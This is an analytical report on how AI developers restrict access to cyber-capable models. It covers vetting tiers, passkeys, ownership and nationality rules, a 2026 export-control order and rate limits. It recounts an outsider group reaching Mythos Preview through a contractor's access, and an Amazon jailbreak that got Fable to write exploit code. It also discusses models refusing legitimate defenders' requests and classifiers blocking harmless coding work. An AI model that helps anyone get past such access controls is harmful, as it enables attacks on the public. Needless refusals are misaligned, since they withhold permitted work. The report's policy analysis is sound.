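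For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires proof that the applicant's job is to attack systems with permission. A company's internal team must show that the company runs a real security programme, for instance with an auditor's certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply professional certificates, published work or a redacted report. A testing firm can instead rely on a single strong credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. Smaller firms without one need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, work contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

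That last route is a sensible concession to small businesses, but a criminal could plan for it by registering a company a year ahead.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. It is moving the original members of Project Glasswing into that tier. Most operators of power grids or water systems do not need Specialized Access, because Defense Access covers protecting such systems.

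Some organisations will not qualify whatever documents they provide. In October Anthropic listed its reasons for refusing organisations. These include that the organisation's main business is not defence against attacks, that Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, and that someone could legally compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capability on or use it for something else.

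Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and those who don't qualify for a higher tier get the lower one if they qualify for that. Approved organisations may use the model on their own code and systems. They need separate approval to use it for clients, even if their own staff run the model and the client sees only a finished report. Anthropic may remove organisations that serve customers without that approval, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all of its workspaces automatically lose access until it is back under the limit.

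None of this changes what the models will do in biology. For biology work, researchers apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says it developed its biology access programme with the US government.

OpenAI runs parallel schemes. Applicants to its trusted access programme for biology must have a verifiable identity, belong to an organisation, be authorised to apply on its behalf, and have a research purpose that fits its mission. Reviewers can spot a mismatch between purpose and mission before the applicant uses the model, for example if a plant-breeding institute asks for help with human viruses. Such mismatches are harder to find in cybersecurity. For a smaller set of institutions, OpenAI also considers biosafety and security controls, and its models still refuse to help those institutions with weapons.

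### What each check proves

An identity check ties an account to a real person. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's version as a government ID check combined with further identity checks and signals about the applicant's device. Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, because a banned person needs another identity, not just another email address. But they do not show what the person does for a living or intends to do with the model, and someone who can pass the check can apply on behalf of someone who cannot.

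Checks on an organisation establish that it exists and that the applicant can act for it. A registered company can still be a front or employ a dishonest person. Evidence of past work rules out more unsuitable applicants, and Anthropic prefers links to public registries because anyone could forge a screenshot. Even so, a certificate in penetration testing proves that the holder can break into computers, which good attackers can do as well as good defenders. Defenders differ mostly in having a record of doing it with permission, and a reviewer sees only the parts of that record that the applicant chooses to submit.

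Other checks protect the account after approval. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The service holds the public key, and the private key stays with the user. At log-in, the service sends a fresh challenge, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. The device ties each key to the genuine site's address, so a fake log-in page can't obtain a signature that works on the genuine site. OpenAI also requires the private key to be on a separate physical device that cannot copy it elsewhere, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count. During registration, the device sends signed information about its hardware model so that OpenAI can confirm it is an acceptable type.

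In August OpenAI announced that all individual members would need hardware keys from 1 September 2026, but it later wrote on its help pages that existing members had until 1 October to comply or lose access. New applicants must register a key before starting the identity check.

A hardware key shows only that whoever is logging in holds the device. That may not be the person who passed the identity check, because a member can lend the key to a friend. The stricter log-in can also harm honest users, since a member who loses every key and recovery code may be locked out of the account for good.

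Single sign-on makes the employer responsible for log-ins. Staff reach the model through the same company account they use for other work, so when someone resigns, the employer can end their access to everything by closing one account. At log-in, the developer learns that the user's company account is still active, but it has to trust the employer to close accounts promptly and run the log-in system securely.

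A developer can accept requests only from a list of approved network addresses, so that a stolen access key doesn't work anywhere else. This doesn't stop a thief who has taken over a computer inside the approved network, or an employee who misuses the model from there.

An approved employee who decides to misuse the model would pass all of these checks. The developer also has to trust that many of the organisation's own controls are in place. For example, Anthropic asks applicants for the upper tiers to attest that they carry out background checks and restrict outgoing network traffic. On its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse and that they work together with its other safeguards.

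### The arithmetic of vetting

Even a good vetting process rejects more honest applicants than malicious ones, because malicious applicants are rare. A good classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones for the same reason. In a hypothetical programme with 10,000 applicants, 20 of them malicious, vetting that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the rest would turn away 18 malicious people and 499 honest ones.

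| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Rejected | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of the 517 people rejected, 499 (about 97%) did nothing wrong, so a rejection is very weak evidence against anyone. The vetting still cuts the share of malicious people from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,700 members.

Suppose the developer adopts a stricter process that rejects 95% of malicious applicants but also 15% of honest ones. It admits one malicious person instead of the two admitted by the first process, and it turns away 998 more honest applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one misuser does. Under the invented figures from the harm formula, a misuser with access causes $100,000 of expected harm a year, half of which he would cause without the model. Rejecting him therefore prevents $50,000 of expected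 harm a year, so the stricter process is worthwhile only if access is worth less than about $50 a year to each of the 998. That seems far too low for a security professional. But if the capability could help someone start an epidemic, the stricter process would be easy to justify.

If everyone may apply three times and each review is independent, only about one honest applicant fails all three, but each malicious applicant's chance of getting in rises to 27%, and between five and six of the 20 succeed. Real reviews are not independent, because an honest researcher who lacks a certificate will still lack it next week, while a forger can learn from each refusal. Repeat applications may therefore help the forger more than the researcher. Access to a human reviewer who can consider unusual evidence would probably help honest applicants more than unlimited retries.

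The 90% figure is the hardest to obtain, because a developer knows how many people it rejected but cannot count the misusers it admitted unless they get caught. It can estimate the figure by hiring testers who try to gain access with false identities, as in the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The table counts people who apply. In the best-known failure of a restricted release so far, the people who got in had never applied.

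On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The same day, a handful of people in a private Discord chat group gained access to the model, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. When Bloomberg published its report two weeks later, the group had been using the model continuously and still had access.

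Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes this environment as one of the computer systems that Anthropic sets aside for outside suppliers. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own system (Tech Brew, 2026).

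Bloomberg reported that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic had stopped them from trying. How carefully Anthropic vetted its 40 partners made little difference, because it also had to control every contractor who could reach the model. Some of its secrecy apparently depended on people not knowing where to look.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. In a group that large, even a small risk per person makes a leak likely. If each of 2,000 people independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does is about 86%. For 75 people it is 7%, and for 25 people it is 2.5%. Anthropic's later limits on approved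 users therefore make sense, but they apply to each organisation, and 40 organisations with 75 users each would still have 3,000 users in total.

Lindner added that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess. Although a state agency would have had the skill and the motive, the Discord group got in through one contractor's access and a lucky inference, which does not prove that anyone else did.

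### Genuine researchers turned away

Verification can also reject people who qualify, though these failures attract less press. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes an apparent case. The poster described himself as a security researcher at a large company who wanted access for his own research. He wrote that Persona had accepted his identity, but that over four or five attempts OpenAI's page kept showing messages that it could not verify him or that his account was ineligible. Anthropic's programme, he said, had accepted him at once. A colleague on his team got through OpenAI's check after several attempts on different devices.

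A member of OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override the result or explain it, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Yet a page invited him to retry. He suspected a bug, perhaps because he had first applied through the form for organisations by mistake. This is one anonymous person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason that it did not share. But without an explanation, an applicant cannot tell whether the result came from a software fault or a judgement about him.

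OpenAI has since admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue members affected, apologised, and asked them to apply again, but did not promise approval. It now lets some applicants try again where the verification page offers it, but still does not allow support staff to override a decision or describe the checks behind it.

A good argument for this secrecy is that an explanation that helps an honest applicant fix a mistake also helps a forger. A developer can still help applicants without revealing much. Anthropic, for example, publishes what evidence it accepts and lets applicants reapply after a week. By early December, however, it was warning that reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

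### The complaint from defenders

Users who qualify for an access tier can still find it too narrow. Some researchers make this complaint about Daybreak Blue, comparing themselves with attackers who use open-weight (downloadable) models without safeguards.

The strength of this complaint depends on how good the open models are. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4‑Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's tests during 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jump in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5. An attacker using an open model with its safeguards removed therefore gets less skilled help, but with every task, while a Blue member has a better model that refuses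 the most aggressive ones. The attacker may well get better help with exploit chains and log-in bypasses, which GPT‑5.6 Sol almost always refuses under Blue.

The developers answer that most defenders do not need those tasks and that the rest can apply for a higher tier. OpenAI recommends starting with Blue, and says it trained GPT‑5.6‑Cyber partly because researchers kept running into refusals. The new model completed 95.0% of the advanced test requests, compared with 57.3% for the earlier GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The company also argues that it can protect organisations that never apply by putting its models into the products of security firms they already use. This is the purpose of the partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

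Anthropic defended narrow access by arguing that no existing safeguards were sufficient. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promised to expand its verification programme in the meantime, and the three tiers followed in October.

Some outside opinion is favorable. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio called OpenAI's two tiers "a good first step" in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

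This answer works better for employees of large firms than for people working alone. An independent researcher who needs to write exploits cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic reserves Red Team Access for organisations, so she has no ordinary way to get the access her work requires from either company. Blue has also become less useful, because its members face the same safeguards as the general public on GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol.

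Access can greatly benefit those who get it. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and smaller projects presumably have undiscovered flaws too. To admit more of their maintainers without admitting many more attackers, a developer could open the upper tiers to individuals with a public record of reporting flaws responsibly. Anthropic already accepts a recent public credit for such a report as sufficient evidence when the applicant is a firm.

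## Restricting use by country, nationality and ownership

A researcher who proves her identity and profession can still be denied access because of where she lives, which passport she holds or who owns her employer. Developers and governments use four kinds of geographic rule, which people often confuse: rules based on the user's location, the user's nationality, the customer's ownership and where the computing happens.

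An Indian citizen might live in Toronto, work for the Canadian subsidiary of a Chinese company and use a model that runs in a data centre in Virginia. Her location, her nationality, her employer's ownership and the location of the computing are tied to four different countries. If the developer says only that it does not serve China, she cannot tell whether her employer's Chinese ownership bars her from using the model.

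| Rule | Usual evidence | Barred users it misses | Permitted users it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's location | Network address, payment details | People who connect through a server abroad | Travellers, and staff whose employer routes traffic through another country |
| User's nationality | Passport | People who borrow an approved account | Permanent residents, if the law treats them like citizens |
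| Customer's ownership | Company register, the customer's own declaration | Companies that hide their owners behind nominees | Companies whose register entry is out of date |
| Place of computing | Data-centre region | Not applicable, because the rule doesn't concern who the user is | Customers whose permitted region has no copy of the model |

Location is easier to check than nationality or ownership. Every request arrives from a network address, and commercial databases record which country each block of addresses belongs to. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats this check by forwarding the user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the developer sees only that server's address. The check is even weaker for requests through an API, because they come from the customer's server, which may be passing on questions from users anywhere. Payment details add some evidence, since the first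 digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it. But an emigrant may keep a card from home, and an employee usually pays with a company card.

A passport proves citizenship but not residence, and some laws depend on both. US export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A developer that checked only passports would therefore deny access to a Chinese citizen with a green card, even though the law allows that person to use the model.

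Where a model runs is the easiest of the four facts for a developer to establish, because the developer knows where its machines are. A hospital may need its patients' data to stay in Europe, and a developer may not want to put a model's weights in a country where someone could seize them. Neither concern depends much on who uses the model. A person in a barred country can send requests to a data centre in a permitted one, so a rule about where the model runs cannot replace rules about the other three.

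### Supported countries and majority owners

Developers usually limit where a model can be used by listing supported countries. Anthropic includes its list in its commercial terms, which bind business customers and their users. A company that builds an app on Claude therefore has to keep its own users within the list. The company probably knows the most about those users, but Anthropic then depends on the company's checks. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

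Some companies got around Anthropic's list by using subsidiaries in supported countries. Anthropic responded on 4 September 2025 with an ownership rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. A company may not use Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction such as China. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

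Anthropic imposes its restrictions mainly because a government can legally force companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services, even if their staff object. Anthropic also fears that such customers could build tools for foreign militaries or train rival models on Claude's answers.

The 50% test is simple only when ownership is direct. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch company, which owns 60% of a German one. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the German one, which is below 50%. But tracing control through the chain puts the German company under Chinese control, because each company has a majority of votes in the next. The German company would probably be barred under Anthropic's broader test of control, but Anthropic's announcement did not explain how it counts or verifies indirect stakes.

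Ownership is also an imperfect sign of who can put pressure on a company. An American company with no Chinese shareholders but a large office in Shanghai may face some of the same demands from the Chinese government as a Chinese-owned company, yet an ownership rule would not restrict it. An ownership rule still has a practical advantage over a nationality rule, because one check on a company covers all its employees.

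### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. By then the project was expanding to more than 15 countries, including Britain, Germany, India and Japan, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*.

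That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

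Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. So it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that had been sending Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable stopped answering the script at 9:59pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

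The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick signed this one and cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against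 a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds.

### The Amazon report

Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter. It acted after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, says the government was worried about access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the flaws as few, minor and already known. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic mentioned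 the exploit code only in its later account.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If these results are right, foreign attackers could get whatever the order denied them from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests while it was trying to get its product back on sale, and they cover only what was in the report, not what else a skilled attacker could have obtained with the same trick.

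### How access came back

Opposition to the order grew within days. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

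On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 US companies and federal agencies qualified, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained unavailable, so for a few days only the version with fewer safeguards was available. This made some sense, since the government could review a list of 100 organisations but not the general public. The same day, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT‑5.6 to a small group of partners.

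Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable resists new ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

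On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick justified lifting the controls by citing Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

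Anthropic published more detailed commitments of its own:

- Government testers get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Anthropic tells the government about significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, and lets it test the new safeguards.
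- Anthropic sets up teams for joint research and provides computing power for government tests.
- Anthropic works with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so some of this predated the order.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over the Amazon report showed that developers and officials had no common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the scale was meant to help companies and governments discuss these risks.

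The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS‑0, which is informational, to CJS‑4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
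- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a level. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS‑0, however easy it is to use.

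Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon technique would probably be rated CJS‑0 under this method, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. The rating would then depend heavily on one comparison, which the developer may be making about its own product. The method also leaves out speed and cost. A model that finds known kinds of flaw ten times faster than its rivals could help a criminal gang considerably without doing anything new.

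The case is also less clear under Anthropic's own rules for Fable. The company sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. It classes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and says Fable blocks many such requests only as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that unlocks only those low-risk requests is minor. But Anthropic classes developing exploits as high-risk, and the Amazon researchers got Fable to write one. Calling the whole incident minor therefore depends on the finding that other models could write that exploit too.

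### Arguments over the order

Much of the case for the order rests on the uncertainty officials faced on 12 June. Anthropic says the model underlying Fable and Mythos can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If one method got past Fable's safeguards, a better version might have given access to the rest of the model's abilities. The government could restore access later, but nobody could take back an exploit once an attacker had it. Mayer Brown is critical of the order's legal reach but accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

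Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce as head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to review letters of this kind.

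Anthropic objected that a single narrow jailbreak was not a good reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Whether switching Fable off is justified depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose officials saw a 5% chance that the jailbreak opened up the model's full abilities, and thought this would cause $1 billion of damage a week. The expected damage would be $50 million a week, or 25 cents for each of 200 million users. Switching Fable off would be justified only if it cost users less than that on average. The shutdown would look reasonable if the estimate of damage were much higher. Even if the estimate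 were much lower, it would be easy to justify an order that affected only a few suspicious accounts.

The legal objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to their home country (a "deemed export"). But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Kessler's bureau advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

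The government could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model, so access amounts to a slow transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. By the same reasoning, answering a question should not count as an export just because someone could use the answers to copy the model. The argument is persuasive, though copying a model from its answers may be easier than recovering source code, and a court could see that as a relevant difference.

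The scope of the order is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order also covered people such as a Canadian nurse or a French accountant. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Restricting use by nationality also poorly addressed the danger described in the Amazon report, since the technique would work just as well for an American criminal. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

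On the public evidence, the order went further than the Amazon report justified. Anthropic could have tightened the classifier while Fable stayed online, perhaps with its cybersecurity features turned off for everyone. But the government may have had better evidence than it has made public, and it may have tried something milder first. Politico, as cited by Bove, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, the letter looks less abrupt.

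### When nobody can check the limit

The order barred only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. A developer that cannot tell which users an export control bars can comply with the law only by barring everyone.

A quick check would not have solved the problem. Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 300,000 are foreign nationals, and a check correctly identifies 99% of them. The check would still let in 3,000 barred people, and each case could be a violation. Wybitul puts the upper price of an identity check at $2 per person, so checking 100 million users could cost as much as $200 million. The developer would also hold identity records for many people who use the model only for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

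Many requests come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig notes that companies build models into internal tools, customer services and autonomous agents, and some of these switch to the newest model automatically. An agent that runs overnight may review code for a team with six nationalities. To comply, the customer would have to trace every tool that calls the model and everyone who can use it.

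A limit should therefore depend on something the developer already knows or can find out in time. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June did this by approving named organisations together with their foreign staff, so Anthropic could check a list of organisations instead of each person's nationality. Developers can also prepare by collecting proof of residence from the members of a vetted programme. When a nationality rule arrives, they can then keep those members online and suspend only the rest. A week's notice would also help, though it would give attackers a week to act before the limit took effect.

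When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again limited access by organisation. It offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to include foreign partners. A company's place of incorporation is much easier to verify than the nationality of all its staff, but the rule kept out a British power company while letting in an American one with many foreign engineers. The limit was also narrower than Anthropic's plan before the order, which was to expand Glasswing to more organisations in the US and overseas.

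It is unclear whether the restriction still applies to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says the model is available to vetted organisations and names no country, which suggests but does not prove that it has eased the rule. Foreign companies may have another way to use Mythos, through the Claude Security code scanner, which moved to Mythos 5 in August. Anthropic's announcement of that change, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), sets no country condition.

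## Setting ceilings on the volume of use

A developer can count a customer's requests without knowing her nationality or who owns her employer, so a ceiling on volume avoids the problem that made Anthropic switch Fable off for everyone. The developer still has to decide what to count, over what period and for whom. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a guide for programmers, titled *Rate limits*, and together the two describe many of the ceilings in use. Several limit tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and writes.

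| Ceiling | What it restricts | Example | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or tokens per minute | Speed | 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2 on the lowest standard tier | Organisation |
| Ramp limit | Sudden growth | A customer's recent peak plus a set step | Organisation |
| Batch queue | Bulk requests waiting to run | 200,000 requests on Anthropic's lowest standard tier | Organisation |
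| Parallel agents | Copies of a model working for one customer at once | Ten agents (invented) | Account |
| Weekly allowance | A subscriber's total use | Up to half of the allowance on Fable 5, in the first week of July 2026 | Account |
| Spending cap | Monthly cost | $500 on the lowest paid tier at OpenAI | Organisation |
| Combined total | Use across several models | One shared ceiling for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Organisation |

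Neither guide gives a cap on how many agents can run in parallel. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's limit of 300 requests a minute for creating agents and their working sessions.

A customer can usually create several access keys for its programs, so a ceiling on each key would do little to restrain it. Both companies therefore apply their ceilings to the whole organisation's combined use. OpenAI also sets limits for each project, but not for each user. If a company builds an app on OpenAI's models, everyone who uses the app shares the company's ceiling. OpenAI advises such companies to cap each user's volume themselves, and to cut off or review anyone who exceeds the cap.

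### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its per-minute ceilings with a method called a token bucket. The tokens in the name are permits and have nothing to do with pieces of text. A bucket holds a fixed number of permits and refills at a steady rate, and each request uses one. Suppose a bucket holds 10 permits and gains one every six seconds, or 10 a minute:

| Time | What happens | Permits left |
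|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The bucket is full. A program sends 10 requests at once, and all of them pass. | 0 |
| 12:00:01 | The program sends another request, and the server refuses it. | 0 |
| 12:00:06 | One permit has arrived. The program sends one request, which passes. | 0 |
| 12:00:36 | The program has waited 30 seconds, and five permits have arrived. | 5 |
| 12:01:06 | After another 30 seconds, the bucket is full again. | 10 |
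| 12:05:00 | The program is still waiting, but the bucket cannot hold more. | 10 |

A simpler system would reset the count at the start of each minute. A program could then send 20 requests in two seconds, 10 at the end of one minute and 10 at the start of the next, while the bucket allows only 10 in that time.

The size of the bucket determines the largest burst, and the refill rate determines the total over a longer period. If the bucket starts full, the program can send up to 20 requests in the first minute but only 610 in the first hour, 600 of them from the refill. Bursts can overload a developer's servers, but the refill rate almost entirely determines how many requests a person misusing the model can send over several days. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, which keeps the refill rate but shrinks the bucket.

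When a ceiling limits the amount of text, a long request uses more of the allowance than a short one. Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, and it refuses further requests once a user reaches any one of them.

### Published limits in late 2026

Anthropic listed three standard tiers on 1 December 2026, and OpenAI listed three paid tiers on 24 November. The ceilings for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra models were:

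| Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 in, 300,000 out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 in, 800,000 out | $200,000 |
| OpenAI Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 |

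New Anthropic customers may start below these figures, in an Evaluation tier, and its largest customers negotiate their own limits.

The spending cap restricts heavy users much more than the per-minute ceilings do. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Help Net Security. A Start customer running at the full token ceilings would spend $8 a minute and reach the $500 cap in just over an hour. A Scale customer would spend $64 a minute and reach $200,000 in about 52 hours. Anthropic then pauses the customer's access until the next month unless it agrees to a higher limit.

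Published ceilings can change within weeks. On 26 September OpenAI's *Rate limits* still listed five paid tiers, and customers had to pay $1,000 to reach the top one. By late November $500 was enough, and the monthly spending cap for a customer who had paid $100 had risen from $1,000 to $5,000.

### Capacity, price or safety

Anthropic says its limits are meant to reduce misuse and manage capacity. OpenAI cites misuse, fair access and the load on its machines. Its example of misuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt the service, which mainly harms OpenAI and its other customers. A ceiling high enough for normal business use can prevent such flooding but still allow plenty of fraud.

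The conditions for raising a ceiling are better evidence of its purpose. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they buy more credit. This makes sense for managing capacity and price, but it is a weak safety measure, because a criminal with $500 can reach the top tier and then spend the credit on the model. Anthropic bases its tiers on a customer's usage history and standing, and describes the low starting limits as part of its defence against fraud and abuse, so those limits are at least partly a safety measure.

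Exemptions from a ceiling can also indicate its purpose. When a program repeatedly sends the same long instructions, Anthropic can store the processed text and reuse it with little computation. It does not count the reused text towards the ceiling on input. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a ceiling of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from storage. This exemption suits a ceiling meant to share out computing power. There would be no obvious reason to include it in a ceiling meant to slow misuse, because a fraudster's repeated instructions are just as harmful when they take less computation to process.

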